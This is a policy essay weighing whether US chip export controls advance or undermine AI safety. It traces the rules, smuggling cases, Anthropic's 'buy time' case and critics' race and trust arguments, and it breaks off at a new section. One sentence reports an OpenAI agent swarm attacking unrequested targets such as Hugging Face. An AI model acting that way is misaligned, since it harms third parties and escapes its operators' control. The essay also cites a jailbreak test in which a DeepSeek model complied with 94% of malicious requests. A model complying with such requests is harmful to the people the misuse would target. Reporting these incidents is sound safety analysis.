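# The factual questions that decide whether chip export controls help or hurt AI safety

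## What the chip controls restrict and how they could affect safety

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced chips used to build and run artificial intelligence, and of the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. Its stated reasons are mostly military. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the BIS release that announced the first rules, cites weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The stated reasons do not include the danger of losing control of AI, so any effect on that danger is a by-product.

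People who work on AI safety argue about the controls because access to chips affects how fast AI advances and who develops it. Safety here means avoiding two dangers: people losing control of very capable AI systems, and someone using such systems to do catastrophic harm. It does not mean American advantage, though people often confuse the two. Some people in the field think the controls give us more time to make AI safe. Others think they intensify a race and damage the chances of cooperation, and some value them mainly as something to bargain with. Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how soon very capable AI will arrive, or whether Americans would use a lead to slow down. Such a question is called a crux if its answer would change someone's verdict on the controls.

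### Why chips matter, and who makes them

An AI model consists largely of its weights, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model. Training uses simple arithmetic, but an enormous amount of it. A leading developer keeps tens of thousands of chips or more working on one model for weeks or months, then needs more chips to serve users and test new ideas. This processing power is usually called compute. Older chips can in principle do the same calculations, but they need more electricity and more machines, and they lose time passing data between those machines, so using them at the largest scales is prohibitively expensive.

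Export controls can work because the supply chain for advanced chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC relies on a few toolmakers, especially ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. American firms supply other tools that every advanced factory needs. The US government uses this dependence to claim authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and it can require a licence even for chips that never enter the United States. China has its own chip designers, most notably Huawei, but its factories cannot buy the best machines.

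Controls at different points in the chip supply chain take effect at different speeds. A ban on chip sales cuts the compute that a Chinese company can add this year, while a ban on chipmaking tools does little this year but delays Chinese factories in making replacements for the chips Nvidia can no longer sell to China. Neither ban stops a Chinese company from renting time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, because only data crosses the border. Preventing that requires a rule about who can use the chips, wherever they are.

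### The rules since October 2022

BIS announced the first rules on October 7, 2022 and phased them in over two weeks, with the chip restrictions taking effect on October 21. Companies now needed a licence to sell chips above a performance threshold to China, or to sell parts for a Chinese supercomputer. The rules also restricted chipmaking tools and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a licence. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the factory restrictions began at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations, well behind what TSMC was already making for Nvidia.

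Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections between chips, which kept them legal. BIS restricted these versions too on October 17, 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped connection speed as a test and added a limit on "performance density", meaning processing power per unit of chip area, to catch designs that split one powerful chip into several weaker ones. The same package extended the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it was buying. BIS also asked for public comments on the risks from companies that rent out computing power, but a rule on that took another three years.

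Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, complied with the 2023 limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 but reversed itself in July, when Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences (Fortune, 2025). The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 on the government's scale. BIS had presumed it would refuse licences to export the H200 to China, but on January 15, 2026 it published a rule that moved the H200 and its equivalents to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). The conditions were fairly strict on paper: total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received, an independent American laboratory had to test samples, and the buyer had to screen out unauthorised remote users.

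After that, Beijing became the obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, under import licences that China's government was granting case by case. By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Either government can now keep H200s out of Chinese data centres, so it is hard to tell how much of China's shortage is due to US controls.

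BIS (2026) announced the rule on remote access on November 15, and it took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. One big Chinese internet company had received more than ten times that many by November.

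Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this line have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Sites that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent a few chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would be enough to run models but would work poorly for training a frontier model, because training needs the chips to work together. The rule also requires licences for more chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. The Biden administration issued that worldwide licensing scheme in its last days, and the next administration never enforced it.

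Congress may tighten the controls further. Lawmakers renewed their efforts in November, after a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, who resigned that month, and an executive of a company suspected of smuggling. One proposal, the Chip Security Act, would make companies track advanced processors (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by December 4 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, though none of the three was yet law. The main chip bill would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

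### Smuggling and rented compute

AI chips are small, expensive and easy to resell. Smugglers typically work through a company in a third country that buys the chips openly and then forwards them. Foreign branches of Chinese firms offer another route. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance dated May 31 that sales to these branches still need a licence.

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore AI data centre company. Greenwood and Cameron (2026) report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that the US Commerce and Justice departments have been investigating it since 2024, when they noticed signs that chips might have gone to restricted destinations. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later, and the Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.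 The listing does not seem to have stopped Megaspeed's imports, since Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that large imports followed. Megaspeed may have bought these chips from server makers, through which Nvidia sells much of its output.

Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* reports a far bigger allegation, that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, helped move 240,000 banned chips into China and was instrumental in more than $7.5 billion of imports. That works out to about $31,000 a chip, which is roughly what chips of this class cost. So if both figures are right, most of those imports ended up in China, which is a much stronger claim than that a small share of chips was diverted.

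Megaspeed denies all the allegations. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia also calls the diversion claims "debunked". The denial would carry more weight if the US government supported it, but the two departments now promise to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". The administration also seems divided over the allegations, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

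There is firmer evidence that some banned buyers obtain chips. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported purchases by institutions that the controls are meant to shut out. But this evidence doesn't establish a national total. Accounts of how many chips one intermediary, Megaspeed, moved range from none, according to the company, to more than twenty times the number of H200s that a large Chinese internet company had legally received by November. Given that range, any single estimate of China's smuggled compute should be treated as tentative, at least until the criminal case produces evidence.

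Compute abroad is even harder to count, because renting it was largely legal before November 2026 and left no customs record. The terms of the H200 licences offer one clue. James put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips and noted that most of them must stay outside mainland China. ByteDance and Tencent alone could therefore have more than 100,000 chips in foreign data centres with US permission, in addition to any that they and others rent from foreign operators.

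### From a blocked chip to a safety outcome

If BIS refuses a licence and a Chinese developer goes without a thousand H200s, whether that makes anyone safer depends on a chain of events, and China can react to each one.

The first step in how chip controls could affect safety is that China ends up with less compute. Its companies can respond by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, buying from Huawei or getting more out of the hardware they have. Its government can invest heavily in domestic chipmaking. A blocked sale therefore reduces China's compute now but may add some back later, and the net effect depends on how fast Chinese chip factories improve.

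Limiting Chinese developers' compute should lengthen the American lead, meaning the number of months by which the best US models precede equally capable Chinese ones. But scarce chips also give those developers more reason to keep up by methods that need less compute. One is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it picks up part of the stronger model's ability. Another is stealing the stronger model's weights, after which the thief needs compute only to run the model.

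The effect on safety also depends on how Americans use a longer lead. They could use it for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. They could also use it for recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. That might turn a lead of a few months into a very large gap in capability, with little time to check anything. Beijing might respond by rushing and cutting corners, pooling the country's chips in one state-run project, or deciding to negotiate.

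Some of the safety benefit of chip controls does not depend on American AI companies showing restraint, because a weaker Chinese model is less useful to a terrorist and less likely to escape its operators' control. But the controls also limit the compute available to Chinese safety researchers.

The net effect on safety can easily change from positive to negative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controls add six months to the lead, American developers would devote half of any extra time to safety, and the rivalry provoked by the controls causes haste that eliminates two months of safety work. The net gain is one month of safety work. If developers would devote only a fifth of the extra time to safety, the controls cause a net loss of almost a month. Nobody has measured what fraction of the extra time developers would devote to safety, or how much safety work the haste would eliminate.

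Smuggled and rented chips make the balance worse, because they ease the shortage the controls create in China much more than they soften Beijing's reaction. Beijing is responding to the policy and to what Washington might do next, as well as to the current shortage. Its reaction may also outlast the restriction that provoked it. When Washington loosened the H200 rule in January 2026, Beijing kept up its push for home-made chips and left most of the H200s in Hong Kong.

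## The case that controls buy time for safety

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He made the safety argument for chip controls in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast (Schneider, 2025). Asked how he came to support export controls after warning for years about AI races, Amodei said that if the United States and China were level, both would have every reason to keep pushing forward, and any American law that slowed US companies would let China pass them. He said a lead would give Americans some time to spare. If the lead were two years, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making AI systems safe. He added that the plan "may be futile".

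Export controls appealed to Amodei because they ease the trade-off between staying ahead and being careful. A country that holds its rival back can keep its lead without speeding up, which leaves more time for care. He didn't think a treaty could do the same, at least not yet, because nobody can impose a law on both Washington and Beijing the way one law can bind all the American companies. He was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation with China, though he thought it worth trying, and he expected it to go far only if someone produced very strong evidence that AI threatened everyone.

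Two years was also the largest lead he thought possible, so he expected the US would eventually have to negotiate an international arrangement for AI. He wanted it to do so from a position of strength.

### Amodei's DeepSeek essay and Anthropic's testimony

The interview followed an argument about whether the controls had already failed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and had apparently cost much less to train. Amodei had just called for strong controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal op-ed he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official. He defended the controls again in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

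Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with the trend. Companies spend such savings on building better models, so cheaper training does not reduce their demand for chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation then in use. Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The $7.5 billion alleged in the Megaspeed case is uncomfortably close to the larger figure.

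The essay is about national power and barely discusses safety. Amodei feared that China would put powerful AI to military use, and he hoped that the United States could use recursive self-improvement to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. That would mean speeding up, the opposite of what he described to Schneider a few days later.

Anthropic made a similar argument in the Senate on December 2, 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, its head of national security, Chhabra (2025), called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He said China has plenty of electricity and talent and meaningfully lags only in compute. The best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones, and manufacturers were making perhaps a hundred times as many. He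 asked senators to keep the chip controls strict, close gaps in the rules on chipmaking tools, restrict remote access to compute and to American models, and promote shared standards for trustworthy AI. He also warned against selling H200s to China, but six weeks later BIS made such sales possible.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei on export controls but doubts that arguing for them in aggressively adversarial terms will lead to good outcomes.

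### The argument step by step

Anthropic later put the safety argument and the national-power argument together in a policy paper, *2028* (2026). The safety part has four steps.

1. **Compute drives capability.** More computation in training produces better models, and fairly predictably. Clever methods help too, but researchers need compute to run the experiments that find them. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in compute to grow into an advantage in methods, all the more so as AI models do more of the research.

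2. **Controls slow China more than the United States.** Chinese executives have said as much. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that bans on chip shipments were. A vice-president at Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the most severe problem in May 2025. But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* blames a shortage of capital as well, particularly at start-ups, so the controls can't take credit for the whole gap.

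3. **A longer lead lowers the pressure to cut corners.** When rivals are level, companies feel pushed to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. This step rests on reasoning more than on evidence. It is also more convincing for governments than for companies, since OpenAI and Google would still be competing with Anthropic if every Chinese developer closed tomorrow. What a lead removes is the objection that a safety law would hand victory to China.

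4. **The leader uses the slack.** Someone has to decide to spend the extra time on safety. The controls do not require it, and Amodei claimed only that it might happen.

Another safety argument for the controls doesn't depend on the fourth step. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a Substack essay, compares the controls to limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, arguing that the fewer people who control very powerful AI, the lower the risk of catastrophe. The essay acknowledges that this leaves open who those few should be, and that American researchers tend to assume the answer is America. It also says that holding back today's Chinese models probably does little for safety, because they seem well below the dangerous level. It favors banning chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad, monitored access to rented compute. The US government has since done nearly the opposite, loosening restrictions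 on chip sales and tightening access to rented compute.

### The 2026 version

By 2026 Amodei wanted American companies to slow down, and chip controls had become a condition for doing so. As recently as June, he had described the controls as one of several policies that keep options open, and had said they were not enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says that calls to slow AI made little sense in 2023. He thinks extra time would have been of little use then, because researchers couldn't learn how dangerous models would behave from the weak ones they had. Now, he says, researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of agents built by OpenAI attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging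 Face. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

But Amodei also thinks the democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. He says a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", because Chinese projects would neglect safety and could give Beijing military dominance (quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). In his September essay, he therefore asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November, he again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

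Amodei wants more time than the current American lead is likely to provide. In May, Anthropic said the United States led by "at least several months", and that a lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible if the government closed the loopholes in the controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. If the lead is about six months, using all of it would give much less than a year or two and leave nothing in reserve. Using a quarter of it, as in Amodei's 2025 example, would give about six weeks. His plan therefore needs either a much longer lead or China's agreement to slow down too.

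In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) is more optimistic because he measures the American advantage in compute, which he puts at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The United States could then give up a few months for safety and still keep pace with Chinese research using only part of its compute. But Parrack says the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy American models, and he thinks American labs are not on course to keep out a determined state.

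Both versions assume that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. Anthropic offers some evidence for this. Only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these test results concern misuse. The comparison favors American developers less on loss of control, since the incident that most alarmed Amodei happened at an American company.

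### What safety rules cost, and what chip sales cost

American opponents of AI regulation often say that safety rules would make the country lose the AI race to China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much such rules would reduce America's lead. He considered the rules in recent state bills, which would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities. He guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that training an upcoming model might cost. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would bring the true figure nearer 1%. He allowed another 1% for future rules, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. A tenfold American advantage in compute would then shrink to about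 9.8-fold.

Chip exports could matter far more. Using projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Alexander wrote that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington allowed the sales Nvidia was then seeking, the ratio would fall to about 1.7.

Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, his safety rules would shorten the US lead by three to six days, while a fall in the compute advantage to 1.7 times would leave a lead of only three to six months. The 1.7 figure counts chips added in one year, not all the chips each country owns, so the lead would shrink that far only if sales stayed high for several years. Events in 2026 did not test the projection, because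 Beijing held back most of the H200s that Washington had approved.

Alexander's comparison is a good answer to politicians who oppose safety rules in the name of beating China while supporting chip sales. It is less relevant to Amodei's plan. Six months of slower progress would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, much more than publishing a policy and running some tests would.

The writer Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that even the inexpensive rules burden companies more than they seem to. He pointed to Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Safety staff could likewise slow every experiment, and the extra compliance might put off talented young researchers. If Krishnan is right, measuring the burden in compute leaves out most of it. A more expensive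 training run sets a company back once, whereas a company that works 10% more slowly falls behind by another five weeks every year.

He also thought Alexander was too sure that China would stay content to follow, given how quickly Beijing can redirect money once it sees an opportunity. Krishnan listed five unknowns, including how fast AI improves and how hard it is to make safe. If each has four possible values, there are 1,024 possible futures, and he thought Alexander's conclusion held in only some of them.

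The two mostly agree on chips. Krishnan calls the embargoes "probably good", even though they help Huawei. His objection arguably makes controls more valuable, because if safety work slows development a lot, the United States needs a bigger lead to do that work without falling behind.

### What has to be true

The case depends on several premises, including that very capable AI will arrive before China can make enough good chips of its own. In 2025 Amodei expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030, and thought China might need 10 to 15 years to catch up in chips. If very capable AI takes 20 years to arrive, most of the time gained through the controls will have come before the critical period.

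American companies must also prevent their models from being stolen. Amodei called protecting the best models from theft by governments for two years "quite challenging", and thought it would take help from US counterintelligence and from AI models themselves. The United States must then use the extra time to work on safety, and that work must produce safer systems. Finally, the controls must not cause so much haste or distrust in Beijing that they do more harm than good to safety.

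### Anthropic's commercial interest

Critics have noted that Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the Chinese researchers whom Stan cites, pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire supported tighter enforcement but accused Anthropic of using export controls as a "rhetorical cudgel" to push for wider regulation that would entrench its position.

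Anthropic responds that it has given up money for its principles. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 the company stopped serving businesses anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies, putting national security ahead of near-term profit. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission.

Anthropic loses sales by turning away Chinese customers, but this also makes it harder for Chinese rivals to copy Claude, so the policy fits self-interest as well as principle. The critics' point is a good reason to check Anthropic's estimates of the lead against other people's, but it does not refute the argument. Alexander and Parrack, who don't sell a model, also make the argument in some form.

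## The case that controls make AI more dangerous

Critics who think chip controls make AI more dangerous have four arguments, which they often don't separate. The first is that the controls convince Beijing it is in a contest, so both countries speed up. The second is that the controls destroy the trust a safety agreement would need. The third is that they push China to make its own chips, which would end Washington's influence over the supply. The fourth is that they help anyone who wants to claim that America must not slow down. The evidence and the remedy differ for each argument. For example, selling chips to China again might restore some trust, but it would not close a Chinese chip factory.

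### Provoking a race

Paul Triolo, who writes about China's technology industry, thinks the arms race has become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he says US officials tried to slow China down because they believed the first country to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches skilled people at nearly all mental work) would gain a decisive advantage. Chinese officials now know about this belief, and if they come to share it, each government will act on its fear of the other. Triolo worries that Beijing might even move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

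In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that such a race would be dangerous, starting from two assumptions that people use to justify racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything. The first is that the country that builds it first would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, a government that sees its rival about to succeed has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. It might hold back if it thought it could still win, but it could think so only in a close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety. On these assumptions, the comfortable lead that Amodei wants is the situation most likely to provoke an attack. Bauschard similarly argues that a huge American lead could look to China like "a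 closing window".

Katzke and Futerman think a race would also make loss of control more likely. They argue that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

But *The Manhattan Trap* does not discuss chip export controls, and it states that keeping a general technological lead "need not include" a race to superintelligence. Its argument counts against the controls only if Beijing sees them as part of such a race. One of its examples could support the controls. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which Washington considers just as bad. Washington will then build it, but if chip controls reduced the risk of China building it to 5%, Washington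 would do better to hold back.

There is decent evidence that Beijing retaliates. By May 2025 it had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and Triolo counts these restrictions as a response to US controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American measures lead China to look for leverage, perhaps around Taiwan.

The claim that Beijing will also respond by rushing to build superintelligence is conjecture. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that talk of a race could provoke China into one, but they don't think China is obviously racing yet. The controls were already four years old when the paper was written. If they had not started a Chinese race by then, they are probably a weaker provocation than critics fear, though China could still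 react later.

The argument is even weaker for the American side, because Chinese success seems to spur Americans on too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that when DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said it showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. If China had plenty of chips, it would probably have more successes that provoke this kind of reaction.

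Some controls may provoke China more than others. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht presents, without fully endorsing, the argument that a ban on chips suited to running finished models could push Beijing into "erratic action". Such a ban would limit how widely China can use AI, visibly going beyond the original aim of the controls.

### Spoiling the trust an agreement needs

Many people in AI safety were dismayed when Washington decided to allow H200 sales. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, the user alesziegler asked what he was missing. He argued in *alesziegler's Quick takes* that if superintelligence might be near, the world needs an immediate international pause, so the United States and China should build trust and avoid hostile acts, above all in AI. He was not very confident that superintelligence built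 in a democracy would turn out well, and he thought the controls made sense only for someone who was.

A commenter who works on export control policy replied that the diplomatic damage was already done, and that China would not forgive the controls just because Washington eased them. alesziegler answered that withdrawing a hostile measure restores some of the lost trust, but not all of it. He compared this to asset prices, which fell when Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs and partly recovered when he partly reversed them.

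Another commenter doubted that easing the controls would make an agreement much more likely, and thought easing them would weaken the fallback plan of using a secure American lead to work on safety. alesziegler conceded that controls help with the fallback. But he would negotiate first and impose controls only as an explicit penalty if China refused, because he feared that imposing them earlier would "poison the well".

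He later added that controls can make a deal less likely by working too well. He expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently behind, so an agreement would have to set the same ceiling for both countries. The bigger the American lead, the more the United States would have to give up. He suggested that this may be why the Cold War nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also thinks China will refuse permanent second place, but concludes that Washington should be ready to threaten trade limits.

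Evidence of Chinese suspicion is easy to find. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the American calls for a slowdown as a way to hold China back. It also notes that Amodei paired his call with a demand for tighter chip controls. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. Chinese state media might say much of this whatever the United States did, and their articles don't show what officials would accept in private.

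Whether more trust would produce an agreement is uncertain. The January 2026 easing was a small test, and China's accusations of containment continued afterward, which counts against alesziegler's view. But it was a poor test because Washington could easily reverse the easing. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that some Chinese commentators cited the H20 as proof that the United States can grant access to chips and quickly withdraw it. However, the two governments said in 2026 that they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt, even though most of the controls were still in force.

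How much lost trust matters depends on what each side expects to gain from racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust can't help. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers that both hold back and will race only if it expects the other to. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

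Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a country should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine. That takes very little trust, so chip controls would have to damage trust enormously to prevent a deal. But if a government thought that racing while its rival held back was worth 9 instead of 2, it should hold back only if *p* was above one in two. The trust argument is therefore most convincing if leaders think they could win a race and survive it.

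An agreement may also need less trust than alesziegler supposes. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

### Losing influence over China's chips

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised Anthropic's *2028* paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He warns that export controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and encourage suppliers to reorganise so that future controls can't reach them. Washington would then have little influence left if AI later became much more dangerous. The controls could also make an agreement harder to verify if verification depends on features built into the chips. Ding accepts that the controls might still be justified despite these drawbacks. He thinks the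 drawbacks matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to change the balance of power, which he considers likely.

Triolo makes the same argument in The Cairo Review. He points to Huawei's efforts to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. He also says that even Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now more or less admits that the controls sped up China's progress in AI.

China's investment in chips is well documented, but it is uncertain how much of it the controls caused. Beijing wanted self-reliance long before October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and in 2017 it announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. alesziegler himself describes catching up as a central aim of the Chinese state, which blames a century of foreign humiliation on technological backwardness. Still, the controls probably gave Huawei customers that no subsidy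 could have, because Chinese AI companies that could buy Nvidia's best chips had little reason to put up with Huawei's.

The January easing did not slow China's push for domestic chips, as it should have if the controls were driving that push. Some Chinese commentary warned that buying H200s would return the country to a dependence it had only just escaped. The controls may have started a push that is now hard to stop, or they may never have mattered much. Either way, selling chips now would restore little influence.

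### Nvidia's version

Nvidia's argument for selling chips to China resembles Ding's but has a different purpose. According to Transformer, the company calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks likewise argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* adds that strict controls shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. That article relied on a claim that AI progress had plateaued, which the advances of 2026 have made outdated.

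Nvidia profits when Chinese developers depend on its chips. That dependence helps safety only if Washington is willing to use it, for example by cutting off supplies at a dangerous moment or by demanding inspections in return for chips. Nvidia campaigns against restrictions, so it is unlikely to support such measures, and its sales to China make Chinese developers more capable.

The dependence may also be weak. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Trump to Sell H200s to China* argued that "there is no addiction" because nearly all the frontier companies now use several kinds of chip and switched within months. If so, selling Nvidia chips to China would not tie its developers to Nvidia for long.

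In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz also objected to the logic. Schmidt and a co-author had described a lunch in China where someone joked that America should sanction China's men's football team too, so that it would improve. Mowshowitz asked whether Americans should also break the players' legs. He thought it absurd to conclude that the United States should remove a handicap because China had succeeded despite it.

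### Helping the opponents of a slowdown

Other critics worry more about the effect on American politics. Transformer describes how technology companies and officials have used talk of a race with China to justify export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Opponents warned on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Talk of a race may also weaken safety advocates in China. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

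Opponents of regulation clearly use the story of a race with China, but it is much less clear that chip controls are what make it persuasive. In 2018, four years before the controls began, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that regulation could make America fall behind China. Sacks used the same story to defend both deregulation and chip sales. Politicians who want a reason not to slow down would probably have found this one without the controls. Amodei, meanwhile, uses the controls to argue for slowing down.

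The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a narrower objection to how safety advocates argue. In the post that mocked Schmidt's reasoning, Mowshowitz wrote that a government that puts winning the race first should at least "try and actually win it". In a comment on the post, Ngo called this a common mistake in AI safety, "jumping down the slippery slope". He said people who think in abstractions see that everyone is likely to slide into a bad outcome, then get annoyed with anyone who isn't sliding. He compared them to the engineer in a joke about the French Revolution who lies under a jammed guillotine and tells the executioners how to fix it. Ngo thought urging the government to win was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation.

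Another commenter, orthonormal, defended Mowshowitz, who believes that nobody should build superintelligence soon. Orthonormal said Mowshowitz was addressing people who want America to build it first, and showing them that even their aim requires keeping chips from China. This explains why Mowshowitz's position is consistent, but it only partly answers Ngo, because a politician who accepts the argument may support chip controls and also become more committed to building superintelligence first.

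Thane Ruthenis went further than Ngo and welcomed American mistakes that left US companies with fewer chips, as long as they delayed AGI by a few years. But he conceded that keeping chips in Western hands would make AGI research easier to ban, if the US government ever decided to.

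## The case that controls are useful mainly as something to trade

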